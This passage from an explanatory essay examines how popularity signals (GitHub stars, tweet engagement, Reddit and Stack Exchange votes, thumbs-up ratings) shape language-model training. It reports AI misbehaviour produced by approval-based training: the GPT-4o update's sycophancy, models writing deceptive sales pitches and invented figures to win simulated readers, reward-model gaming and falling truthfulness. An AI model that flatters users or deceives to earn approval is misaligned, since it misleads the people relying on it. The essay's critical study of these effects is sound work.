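| HumanEval, 100 attempts | 35 → 30 | 33 → 30 | 36 → 31 |
| MBPP, one attempt | 23 → 18 | 25 → 19 | 27 → 24 |
| MBPP, 100 attempts | 54 → 49 | 64 → 59 | 67 → 63 |
| Missing line | 64 → 54 | 61 → 57 | 42 → 37 |

The model trained on starred code did worse in all 15 comparisons. With 100 attempts, it scored 3 to 5 percentage points lower in these rounded figures (the paper gives 3 to 6). With one attempt, which is closer to how people use a coding assistant, it scored 11 to 33 percent lower in relative terms.

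All 15 comparisons come from a single pair of models, so they don't show how much the scores would vary if the team repeated the training. But the same experiment gives a rough idea, because it also tested three filters unrelated to popularity. One selected files by their share of comments, one removed more near-duplicates, and one removed files that looked garbled. The effect of these filters on the scores for 100 attempts ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4. The star filter lowered scores by at least 3 points in every language on both sets of problems, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

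The missing-line test is weaker evidence. Another language model wrote the functions, and a different line that worked just as well was marked wrong, so the test partly measures whether a model writes code like that other model.

The star filter helped slightly in one other test, in which the models wrote a short description of what a Python function does. The model trained on starred code scored 18.04 for overlap with the human-written description, against 17.67 for the one trained on everything. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute differences on this test to the amount of Python in the training data, and the filter had raised Python's share from 28 to 32 percent. Popular projects may also have better documentation, because strangers have to be able to use them.

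### Whether less data explains the loss

The star filter removed more than two thirds of the data, so the filtered model may have done worse because it had less to learn from. Each model was trained on 118 billion tokens, counting repeats. If a token is about three characters long, the full dataset contained about 90 billion tokens and the starred files about 28 billion. The unfiltered model therefore went through its data about 1.3 times, and the filtered model more than four times. A model usually learns less from a repeated file than from a new one.

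Ben Allal and colleagues answer that the two models' HumanEval scores diverged early in training, which indicates that data quality mattered too. This argument is reasonable because, on the estimate above, the filtered model would not have started repeating the starred files until about a quarter of the way through training. A gap that opened before then must come from what the files contained.

But this doesn't show that starred files are worse than the others. A model might learn less from a narrow collection than from a broad one, even if every file in the narrow one is good. Training a third model on a random 83 gigabytes of the unfiltered code would have helped to separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its selection, but the team didn't report one. The other filters give some evidence about the amount. Removing more near-duplicates shrank the data by 20 percent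 and raised the 100-attempt scores in all three languages. The comment filter removed as much data and made little difference. Losing a fifth of the data evidently does no harm when the lost files add little, but this doesn't show what happens when two thirds is removed.

### OpenCoder's repeat of the experiment

In *OpenCoder*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated the test while building an open code model. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on all their code data and one on only the files with at least 5 stars. The model trained on the full data again performed better, so the result doesn't depend on one team's data or code.

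They also compared the models' training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. The model trained on starred code had the lower loss, although it did worse on the tests. Huang and colleagues assume that starred code is of higher quality but less diverse. They plotted numerical summaries of the files' content and found that the star filter changed the overall distribution considerably. They also noticed a lot of well-structured, algorithm-rich code, apparently among the files the filter had removed.

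Lost diversity is a plausible explanation, but the lower loss is poor evidence that starred code is better. Each model's loss was measured on its own training data, so the two figures refer to different texts. Starred files might be easier to predict because popular projects follow the same conventions and use the same libraries. More training passes over the smaller dataset would also lower the loss.

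Another experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the idea that variety matters more than volume. They removed duplicates from GitHub's Python code in two ways. Comparing whole repositories left 99 billion tokens, while comparing individual files left 33 billion. The model trained on the smaller set did much better on HumanEval and MBPP. About 68 billion of the 99 billion tokens were in files that copied or nearly copied others. Removing these copies discarded about two thirds of the data and improved the model, whereas the SantaCoder team got a worse model when they discarded a similar share by popularity.

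OpenCoder's final recipe still uses stars, but only to choose between copies of a file. Nearly 75 percent of the files the team collected were exact duplicates. From each group of duplicates, they kept the file with the most stars and the most recent change. When the copies are identical, this doesn't reduce the dataset's variety, because the same text remains whichever copy they keep.

Broader pretraining data also helped in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), a paper about DeepMind's system for programming contests. It compares billion-parameter models that had different pretraining data and could generate 100,000 solutions to each problem and submit ten. The model pretrained on GitHub code in all languages solved 21.5 percent of the problems, compared with 15.5 percent for the model pretrained on Python alone. A model pretrained on a collection of mostly ordinary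 text solved 21.2 percent. The comparison did not involve popularity, and the Python-only model also had less data and had to write all its solutions in Python. Still, the result suggests that keeping only the data that looks most relevant can hurt performance.

The tests may also favour unpopular code. HumanEval and MBPP test whether a model can write short, self-contained functions, like those students write as exercises and upload to repositories with few stars. Popular repositories are more likely to contain large frameworks, in which most files make sense only together with others. The star filter may therefore have removed much of the code that most resembled the tests. It could have a different effect for programmers who work on large projects, but neither experiment with stars measured that.

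### Dolma's bundle of rules

Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) seem to have found the opposite in *Dolma*, where they compared two sets of rules for filtering code. The basic set removes repeated licence texts and files that consist mostly of data. The extended set adds StarCoder's star rule and its rules against web pages that contain little code and files with too few or too many comments. The extended set gave better results, so they adopted it.

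The team added all of StarCoder's rules at once, so the star rule might have helped, had no effect, or done harm that the other rules outweighed. The rule about comments could explain some of the improvement, since a similar rule gave SantaCoder's models small gains on HumanEval.

The measures also differ from those in the other two experiments. Soldaini and colleagues tested how well their models predicted existing code, including the code in HumanEval, and how well they did on eight tests of general knowledge and common sense. They did not test whether the models could write working programs, which they say models this small usually can't do before further training. A model may predict standard solutions better without being better at solving problems.

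For the vote threshold on Reddit comments, they rely on precedent instead of an ablation.

### Popular and unpopular tweets

"Brain rot" is a popular term for the supposed effect of too much trivial online content on the human mind. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked whether something similar happens to language models. They took a million public posts from Twitter (now X) and defined a tweet's popularity as its total number of likes, retweets, replies and quotes. They then took four finished models, Llama 3 8B from Meta and three Qwen models from Alibaba, and trained each one further on about 1.2 million tokens of tweets, going through the tweets three times. Finally, they trained each model on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers to restore its ability to respond to users.

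In the main comparison, the researchers trained one version of each model on tweets of fewer than 30 tokens with a popularity above 500, which puts them in the top 3 percent. They trained the other on tweets of more than 100 tokens with no reactions. Because the two sets differ in both popularity and length, they also tested popularity alone on Llama 3 8B. The table below combines those results with two comparisons they added, using randomly chosen tweets and ordinary web pages.

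ARC-Challenge has 1,172 school science questions, which the models answered after being prompted to reason step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. The AdvBench score measures how readily a model complies with harmful requests, so lower is better.

| Further training of Llama 3 8B | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
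| Unpopular long tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Unpopular tweets of any length | 70.7 | 83.9 | 64.8 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Popular short tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Popular tweets of any length | 54.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |

When only popularity differed, the model trained on popular tweets scored 16.6 points lower on ARC-Challenge than the one trained on unpopular tweets. The test has 1,172 questions, so the choice of questions could account for a difference of only about 4 points. Length can't explain the gap either. In the full collection, tweets with a popularity above 500 are about 10 percent longer on average than tweets with no reactions. The popular ones make up 2.84 percent of the tweets and 2.86 percent of the tokens, while those with no reactions make up 42.68 percent of the tweets but only 38.99 percent of the tokens.

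Most of the gap between the models trained on popular and unpopular tweets comes from the popular tweets, rather than from unpopular tweets being unusually good training text. The model trained on random tweets scored 12.7 points higher than the one trained on popular tweets and 3.9 points lower than the one trained on unpopular tweets.

However, comparing with the base model's score of 77.2 exaggerates the damage from popular tweets, because further training on ordinary web pages also lowered the score, by 10.6 points, almost half the loss after popular tweets. On AdvBench, though, the model trained on popular tweets of any length got a lower risk score than those trained on random tweets or web pages. In the test of length alone, short tweets gave a risk score of 89.8 and long ones 61.2, so the increase in risk seems to come mainly from short tweets.

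### What the tweets changed in the model

Most of the drop in score on ARC-Challenge seems to come from skipped reasoning. The version of Llama trained on popular short tweets got 501 questions wrong, and in 75 percent of those cases it gave no reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it. For the version trained on short tweets regardless of popularity, the figure was 30 percent. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the gap between the models trained on popular short tweets and on unpopular long tweets shrank from 14.9 points to 4.6, so the ability to answer directly had declined much less.

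This is what one would expect from a model that imitates its training data, because tweets rarely work through a problem step by step. But tweets without any reactions rarely do so either, and the experiment doesn't show why the popular ones did more harm. Xing and colleagues found that the popular short tweets in the main comparison were angrier and more negative than the other set, and used "I" and "me" more often. They treat these differences only as possible causes.

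Duplicates may also have contributed to the gap. Among the unpopular long tweets, 14.1 percent were exact copies of others, compared with 5.1 percent of the popular short ones. Xing and colleagues conclude that duplication can't explain the gap, because the worse-performing model had the less repetitive data. But if almost any further training on tweets damages a finished model, a repetitive dataset might do less damage because it contains less new text. Consistent with this, when the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, to a tenth of its usual value, the model trained on popular short tweets did almost as well as the base model on ARC-Challenge without reasoning (46.3 against 47.5).

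Even ten times as much instruction training as before did not fully undo the damage. The model trained on popular short tweets still scored 17.3 points below the base model on ARC-Challenge.

### How far the tweet results generalise

Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four models. It scored 14.9 points lower on ARC-Challenge after training on popular short tweets than after training on unpopular long ones, while the gaps for the three Qwen models were 6.7, 4.5 and 3.9 points. The popularity-only test covers only Llama, so its 16.6-point gap probably overstates the effect on a typical model. Some of the paper's scores also differ between tables. Without reasoning, the base model scores 47.5 on ARC-Challenge in the main results and 53.2 in a later comparison, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

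The experiment also differs from ordinary pretraining, in which tweets are mixed with books, code and web pages, and the model is trained on them long before it learns to answer questions. Here, a finished model was trained further on tweets alone. Replacing even a modest share of the popular short tweets with unpopular long ones weakened the effect. When popular short tweets made up a fifth of the further training and unpopular long ones the rest, Llama scored 71.2, less than a point below its score with no popular tweets. With an even split, it scored 69.3.

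The results are more relevant to a developer who keeps updating a finished model with popular online content. Xing and colleagues describe their work as a pilot study of one platform and say that results may differ on forums such as Reddit, which have longer arguments and explanations. Their cutoff, a popularity above 500, is also much stricter than WebText's minimum score of 3, so the experiment is better evidence about selecting the most popular posts than about WebText's rule.

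### When breadth beats approval

Filtering by popularity improves data quality more when popularity and quality are closely correlated, but it also reduces variety. For stars, the improvement is probably small. In the vote model, where the correlation between score and correctness was 0.3, keeping the top 31 percent would raise average correctness by only a third of a standard deviation. The correlation for stars may well be lower, as Hasabnis found practically the same number of security errors in repositories with many stars as in those with few.

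The downside of filtering depends on how much spare data a builder has. DataComp-LM's filter discarded nine out of ten pages and still improved the models, but it was choosing from a large part of the web, so there were always new pages to replace the discarded ones. SantaCoder's models trained on more tokens than their whole dataset contained, so discarding files with the star filter meant repeating the remaining files more often.

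Soldaini and colleagues faced this trade-off when removing hateful and sexual content from Dolma's web pages. A strict cut-off removed 29 to 35 percent of the text and generally gave better models than a lenient one, which removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent. They chose the lenient one anyway because they needed between two and three trillion tokens for the final dataset. They trained each test model on only 150 billion tokens, so the strict filter did not reduce the amount of text used to train those models. Such short experiments can make a filter look better than it would be in a full training run.

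The kind of data removed also matters. Soldaini and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture with 4.9 percent academic papers predicted scientific text almost as well as one trained on a mixture with 24.2 percent, whereas a model trained only on web pages did worse. Halving the amount of text on a common subject may therefore do little harm, while removing the last few documents on a rare one could do a lot. Popularity filters are likely to remove those last few documents because rare subjects have small audiences. For example, a correct program that calculates tides for a single harbour may have only two stars.

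Strict selection seems to work better late in training, when the model has already seen a broad range of text. Huang and colleagues found that OpenCoder got much worse when they left the highest-quality data out of its last stage of pretraining, even though 84 percent of the data in that stage came from the ordinary mixture. They also trained a small model to follow instructions, first on varied data of lower average quality and then on a narrower set of high-quality code examples. This model solved 70.1 percent of HumanEval's problems, compared with 55.5 percent when they mixed the two kinds of data. But their high-quality data consisted of selected algorithmic code and model-generated examples, so the experiments don't show whether the most upvoted answers would work as well.

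## What does a model learn when the audience's vote is its training target?

A filter uses votes once, to choose which human text a model is trained on. Developers can also make approval the training goal. They train a reward model to predict which answers people will approve of, then adjust a language model until its own answers get high predictions. Those answers don't have to resemble anything people have written, which adds a risk of extremal Goodhart. The language model can get high predictions for kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the posts the reward model learned from, and for those answers a high prediction may no longer mean that people would approve.

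### From two answers to a reward

The raw material is a question with two answers, one of which did better with voters. The reward model reads the question with each answer and gives each answer a number, r. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained their reward models to make the following quantity as small as possible over millions of pairs:

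log(1 + e^(r_worse − r_better))

The training loss is 0.69 when the model gives both answers the same score. It falls to 0.13 if the answer voters preferred scores 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if that answer scores 2 points lower. Training reduces this loss, so the model learns to give higher scores to answers that resemble those voters have preferred. A 2-point lead corresponds to a predicted 88 percent chance that voters preferred the higher-scoring answer.

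The developer can then use rejection sampling, which means having a language model write several answers to a question, keeping the one with the highest score and training the model to imitate it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, from a textbook on learning from human feedback, covers this method as part of the simplest complete path from a pretrained model to one tuned to people's preferences. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, gets a score and changes slightly so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats many thousands of times.

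In the earlier vote model, a post's score was 0.3C + 0.6A + noise. Nobody can predict the noise from the text, so a perfect reward model trained on these votes would learn 0.3C + 0.6A. A real one may do worse, because checking a claim takes knowledge, while a joke or a confident tone is easy to recognize. The table shows the average correctness and appeal of the top 1 percent of answers under three selection methods.

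| Top 1% selected by | C, if C and A are unrelated | A, if C and A are unrelated | C, at correlation −0.6 | A, at correlation −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | +0.80 | +1.60 | −0.16 | +1.12 |
| A perfect reward model | +1.19 | +2.38 | −0.33 | +2.31 |
| A reward model that detects only appeal | 0 | +2.67 | −1.60 | +2.67 |

When correctness and appeal are unrelated, a perfect reward model picks more correct answers than the votes it learned from, because it removes the luck in them. When true answers tend to be unwelcome, removing the luck doubles the damage. A reward model that detects only appeal does ten times as much damage as the votes. The weights are still made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. Training on predicted votes strengthens whatever the reward model learned about the voters, good or bad.

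Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in 2024 about reward models in general, most of which learn from paid raters. He called their scores a proxy for "what looks good to humans" and warned that a model trained on them for too long learns to game them.

### Nearly seven million pairs from Stack Exchange and Reddit

Comparisons by paid raters are expensive, so Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether free votes could do part of the work. Their reward models learned from public data first, and then from a small set of comparisons for the task at hand. For each answer on Stack Exchange, the researchers computed

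score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number

and added 1 if the asker had accepted the answer. Answers with a negative total got −1. For each question they drew two answers with different scores, and they skipped the question if there were none.

Under this formula, answers with 7 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they can't form a pair. Each additional point takes about twice as many votes, and acceptance by the asker adds one point. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes therefore scores 4, the same as an unaccepted one with 11 to 21. Treating near ties as ties is sensible because luck has a large effect on vote counts. But the formula ignores dates, so a mediocre answer that has collected votes for ten years can outscore a better one from last month.

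This gave 5.8 million training pairs. Reddit supplied another 1.1 million, each consisting of two comments at the same place in a discussion, with the more upvoted one as the winner. The researchers used only subreddits that they believed had the best data, including r/askscience and r/AskHistorians, but also r/Showerthoughts and r/mildlyinteresting, where there is seldom a correct answer to vote for. They added 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia, in which the better text was the version an editor had restored after suspected vandalism, a label closer to correctness than a vote is.

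Askell and colleagues tested the reward models on choosing between summaries, picking the sensible continuation of a story, and making ethical judgements. With only 500 comparisons from a new task, models with more than about a billion parameters did clearly better if they had first learned from the public data. With 5,000 comparisons, the advantage was smaller. Stack Exchange pairs made up about 70 percent of that data, so programmers' votes apparently taught the models something about quality that carried over to summaries of articles.

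The preferences that carried over seem to have been fairly coarse. Askell and colleagues presented the same pairs in two ways. In one, the model learned that answer A beats answer B. In the other, it learned that the label "good" fits A better than "bad" does, and the reverse for B. The good-or-bad version was about 5 points more accurate on later tasks with 500 comparisons, and 2 points more accurate with 5,000. They suspect that a model has to unlearn a detailed ranking learned from one audience before it can pick up a different one. If they are right, votes are more useful for separating good answers from bad than for ranking them finely, which fits the earlier argument that a vote threshold helps mainly by removing junk.

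The same paper also compared reward models with models trained only to imitate the better answers. In one test, a reward model trained on Python functions that passed or failed their tests was about as good at picking out a working function as an imitator trained only on the correct ones. The researchers note that their imitators had already seen a great deal of Python, which made them hard to beat. The reward model did far better than the imitator on summaries, where one can be better than another but neither is "correct". A developer who has reliably correct demonstrations may therefore gain little from a reward model. Reward models help more when answers differ by degree, and the result then depends on whose preferences they were trained on.

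### Pairs in which the later comment won

Early comments get more votes partly because more people see them, so one comment may outscore another simply because it is older. To control for this, Stanford's Human Preferences dataset (2023) includes only pairs in which the higher-scoring comment was not posted first, so longer exposure can't explain its higher score.

The dataset has 385,000 pairs from 18 question-and-answer subreddits on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Posts needed a score of at least 10, and comments at least 2. A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, has over a million pairs and includes Stack Exchange as well as Reddit.

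The correction is only partial, because early votes can still attract later ones, as the dataset's Stanford builders acknowledge. They also warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources. They make an exception for r/AskHistorians, where strict moderators expect citations.

The builders report that a moderately sized language model, trained on all these pairs, picks the winner of a new pair 72 to 73 percent of the time, and between 65 and 80 percent in individual subreddits. Guessing would give 50 percent. Zayats and Ostendorf had found that a comment's words added little to predictions based on its setting. The Stanford result suggests that the words matter more when the answers compared are to the same question and the winner had no head start.

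A reward model can predict the winning answer well without having learned why it won. Its only input is text, and it will use any feature of the text that goes with winning, whether accuracy, length or a reassuring tone. One result hints that much of what it learns is specific to the topic. According to Stanford's builders, a model trained on cooking questions does poorly on questions about cars. Knowledge of cooking would not transfer to cars, but a general sense of what a helpful answer looks like should have.

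### Six models trained to earn Reddit karma

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used votes to train models. They took about 400,000 comments from 14,000 subreddits and labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40 percent of the score of the comment it replied to. A reply to a comment with 1,000 points needs 400, while a reply to one with 5 points needs only 2. This adjusts for the size of the community but not for exposure, so a good reply far down a long thread may still fall below the threshold.

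They trained a reward model with a billion parameters to predict the label from the discussion and the reply, and it was right 70.8 percent of the time on new comments. Then they used reinforcement learning to train six language models to write replies that the reward model scored highly. The models came from the Falcon, LLaMA and Pythia families and ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained each one twice from the same starting point and with the same reward model, once on responses to ordinary chatbot conversations and once on responses to Reddit threads.

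In the table, the humour test measures whether a model recognises jokes. TruthfulQA tests resistance to common falsehoods, and a score closer to zero is better. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam from the DataComp-LM experiments. Each cell gives the score before training, after training on chats, and after training on Reddit threads.

| Model | Humour (%) | TruthfulQA | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
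| Falcon-1B | 49.8, 51.4, 52.7 | −23.3, −34.6, −31.1 | 39.3, 39.1, 36.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 51.2, 52.8, 53.5 | −21.6, −35.1, −38.4 | 65.3, 64.3, 62.3 |
| LLaMA-8B | 50.9, 51.2, 51.6 | −23.0, −36.2, −31.0 | 54.1, 53.7, 53.2 |
| Pythia-70M | 48.9, 50.0, 50.0 | −17.5, −19.4, −5.4 | 19.8, 19.2, 19.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 50.0, 50.1, 50.1 | −23.2, −37.4, −5.4 | 23.3, 22.9, 22.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 49.9, 51.0, 51.5 | −26.8, −34.9, −21.0 | 24.8, 24.1, 24.3 |

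Humour recognition improved in every model after training on Reddit votes, but by at most 2.9 points. All the scores are close to 50 percent, so if half the texts in the test are jokes, even the best model did little better than guessing.

After training on chats, all six models scored lower on TruthfulQA, five of them by a wide margin. The models saw no Reddit threads during this training, so the drop came through the reward model or from the reinforcement learning itself. Scott and Roberts conclude that the conflict between approval and accuracy lies in the reward. They rejected the explanation that training had made the models forget what they knew, because MMLU scores barely moved.

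The paper's abstract reports that factuality fell "consistently" in all conditions, but its own table shows that all three Pythia models scored better on TruthfulQA after training on Reddit threads than before. The training is unlikely to have made them more truthful. The models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters started almost 6 points apart but ended with nearly identical scores, −5.435 and −5.436. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to acquire exactly the same knowledge of common misconceptions, so the training probably damaged both in a similar way that happens to score well on this measure.

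Scott and Roberts don't explain how they calculated the TruthfulQA scores, but negative numbers of this size look like log-probabilities, which would measure how likely a model is to produce certain answers word for word. If so, a model that learned to write in a chattier style could score lower without becoming less accurate. The study also doesn't compare these models with ones trained the same way on another reward, such as one based on paid raters, so it's unclear how much of the fall is due to Reddit's voters. It is still good evidence that a reward built from votes doesn't protect accuracy, but weaker evidence that such a reward harms accuracy.

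The side effects were mixed. After training on chats, five of the six models produced less toxic text, but after training on Reddit threads, three became more toxic and three less. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, showed no statistically significant overall change after training on chats. The two Falcon models' scores fell from 0.48 to 0.38 and from 0.47 to 0.36, LLaMA-8B's rose slightly from 0.998 to 1.011, and the Pythia models' stayed near zero. Votes may not teach flattery, since Reddit voters are mostly bystanders and may enjoy seeing someone contradicted.

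### When a better predictor of votes trained a worse model

Scott and Roberts also built a reward model that took into account each comment's subreddit and posting time. It predicted votes 3 to 4 percent more accurately than their simpler reward model, but training Falcon-1B with it gave worse results. Humour recognition fell from 49.8 percent before training to 49.1 percent. The toxicity score rose from 0.058 to 0.100, whereas the simpler reward model had lowered it to 0.041. Sycophancy also rose.

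Scott and Roberts attribute this to shortcut learning. If the reward model can predict a comment's score from the subreddit and the hour, it has less need to learn about the reply itself. That information is useless for judging a chatbot's answer, which has no subreddit. However, they tried the informed reward model on only two small models. On the other one, Pythia-1B, it did worse on humour and stereotypes but better on toxicity and sycophancy.

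Even so, a reward model trained on votes to predict the whole score as well as possible also learns to predict exposure, which can't teach a language model anything about writing. Stanford's builders removed some of the effect of exposure before training, but had to discard many pairs to do it.

### Training on the message that readers chose

A developer can ask an audience directly instead of using a reward model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave language models three tasks that depend on approval: writing sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to be persuasive but stay true to the product description, biography or article.

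For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. Each reader had a short biography, sometimes that of a film character such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The researchers then trained the model to reproduce only the message that most readers preferred. This is ordinary imitation, and differs from using a vote threshold only in that the model wrote the examples itself. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the readers had thought about the two messages.

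El and Zou did this with two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and tested each on 1,024 new items per job. GPT-4o checked every message for problems, and the table gives the percentage flagged.

| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, winners | Qwen, winners and thoughts | Llama, before | Llama, winners | Llama, winners and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
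| Sales pitch is deceptive | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Campaign text uses populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Campaign text has invented figures | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social post has invented figures | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social post encourages unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

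The paper's summary reports relative changes, which sound much larger than the absolute ones. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is a rise from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of Qwen's social posts, or from 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Its 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing is a change from 2.28 to 2.60 percent for Llama, or from about 23 sales pitches to 27. The summary presents that rise alongside a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. In the version with the 6.3 percent gain, deception rose by only 5.7 percent.

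"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what the check detected, which was any number that did not appear in the source. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. That is a bad error in a news report, but the check would also count a true figure that the model added from its general knowledge as disinformation.

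In Llama's social posts, by contrast, the rate of invented figures fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent while the posts became more popular with the simulated readers. These readers therefore did not reward invented figures in themselves. Llama had started with far more invented figures than Qwen, and the two ended close together, so both models may have moved towards a style that these readers liked.

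A repeat of the experiment gave weaker results with an audience described only by age, sex, education and income instead of by biographies. Populist language and deceptive sales pitches again became more common, with average relative increases of 19 and 18 percent. Invented figures in campaign texts did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. El and Zou accept that the harm depends on the audience and the type of problem.

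The flagged messages are too rare to explain why the trained models won. After training on both the winning pitches and the audience's thoughts, Llama wrote sales pitches that beat the original model's in 55.9 percent of contests, 5.9 points above an even split. At most 2.6 percent of these pitches were deceptive. Even if every deceptive pitch won, and would have won half the time without the deception, that would add only 1.3 points. Most of the gain must come from other things, such as livelier wording, and the false claims seem to accompany them. Filtering out the deceptive pitches before training would therefore probably lower the win rate only slightly.

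Simulated readers may like things that real people don't, so El and Zou showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to 38 people and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly the rate among simulated readers. El and Zou calculate that chance would produce such a result less than once in a thousand tries, but they treat every answer as independent. Each pair was judged by 19 people, who would tend to agree if one pitch was plainly better. If the correlation between their answers was 0.1, Kish's formula makes the 925 answers equivalent to about 330 independent ones. The result would then be 2.3 standard errors from an even split instead of 3.8, which is still unlikely to be luck.

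The human test covers only sales pitches from one model. It shows that the pitches' appeal carries over to real people, but it is unknown whether real readers would also have rewarded the invented figures. El and Zou point out that people, unlike their simulated readers, can look things up and penalise a fabrication.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a working product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards already used in reinforcement learning. The new version, which reached all users on 25 April, flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

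Besides using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. A few days earlier, in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

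Nobody outside the company can check this account, and no experiment has separated the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is simpler than on Reddit. A Reddit comment that flatters the person who asked has to win over bystanders, who have no reason to enjoy the flattery, whereas a thumbs-up comes from the person being flattered. Nobody else sees the conversation, so no one else can downvote an answer that calls a user's foolish plan brilliant. The condition that voters lose something by being wrong also fails, because the user may lose a great deal, but only weeks after pressing the button.

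OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. Before the release, the company had tried the update on a small number of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the old version, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users liked the update. But the test measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it was very unlikely to reveal problems caused by training on approval.

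Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone. None of the company's formal tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to hold back a release over a model's behaviour even if users in a trial prefer that model.

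## Would an imitator of the most-upvoted people surpass them in persuasion or in competence?

A model trained to earn approval can drift away from anything people have written. An imitator looks safer, but one that copies the most upvoted people might still become more persuasive than any of them without being right more often.

### How an imitator could surpass its authors

Suppose a retired engineer writes a superb answer about why a bridge collapsed, and it gets thousands of votes, while her other comments, about football, get two or three each. Of her posts, a dataset of highly upvoted writing will include only the bridge answer, so a model trained on it learns from an ordinary author at her best. If the model writes at that level every time, it is better than she usually is without exceeding her ability.

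In the vote model, the top 1 percent of posts by votes averaged +0.8 for correctness and +1.6 for appeal. Suppose half of the variance in each comes from differences between authors and half from differences between posts by the same author. The people who wrote those top posts would then average +0.4 for correctness and +0.8 for appeal across all their posts. A model that always matched the top posts would exceed their averages on both, but by twice as much on appeal.

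Correctness is also harder to carry over to a new question than style. The engineer was right about the bridge because she knew about bridges, and she stayed out of discussions of tax law. A chatbot has to answer questions about both. It can copy her clear, confident manner on any subject, but it can match her accuracy only where it learned the facts from its training data.

An imitator that learns from many authors becomes competent over a wider range than any of them, though not better than the specialists on their own subjects. Nobody could write good answers for all 174 Stack Exchange sites that the LIMA team drew on, but a model can learn something from each.

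On questions with a definite answer, an imitator can be right more often than the typical person it imitates. Suppose 60 percent of the answers to a question give the correct figure and the rest give various wrong ones. A model that reproduces this mixture will be right 60 percent of the time. If its developer sets it to always give the most likely answer, it will be right every time, much as a majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters in Condorcet's jury theorem. But if 60 percent of the answers repeat a popular misconception, the same setting will make it wrong every time.

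Imitation generally stops near the level of the chosen posts, because the model is trained to predict them. If its writing became more appealing than the posts, it would predict them less well, and further training would push it back toward their level.

If the developer repeats rejection sampling, training the model each round on its own winning answers, nothing reverses the gains from earlier rounds. The best of 12 attempts is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean on whatever the judge measures, and the next round starts from there. The table shows three such rounds under different judges.

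| Whose writing | Average correctness | Average appeal |
|---|---|---|
| All authors | 0 | 0 |
| Authors of the top 1% of posts, usual level | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| The top 1% of posts, and a model that imitates them | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| That model after three rounds, judged by predicted votes | +3.0 | +6.0 |
| After three rounds, by a judge who notices only appeal | +0.8 | +6.5 |
| After three rounds, by a reliable test of correctness | +5.7 | +1.6 |

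Only about one post in a billion would reach an appeal of +6, so it is outside the human range for practical purposes. The calculation assumes that correctness and appeal are unrelated, and that the model's answers stay as varied as ordinary posts. In practice, the answers would become more alike with each round, so the gains would shrink, though their direction would still depend on the judge.

### Copying persuasive conversations and choosing persuasive replies

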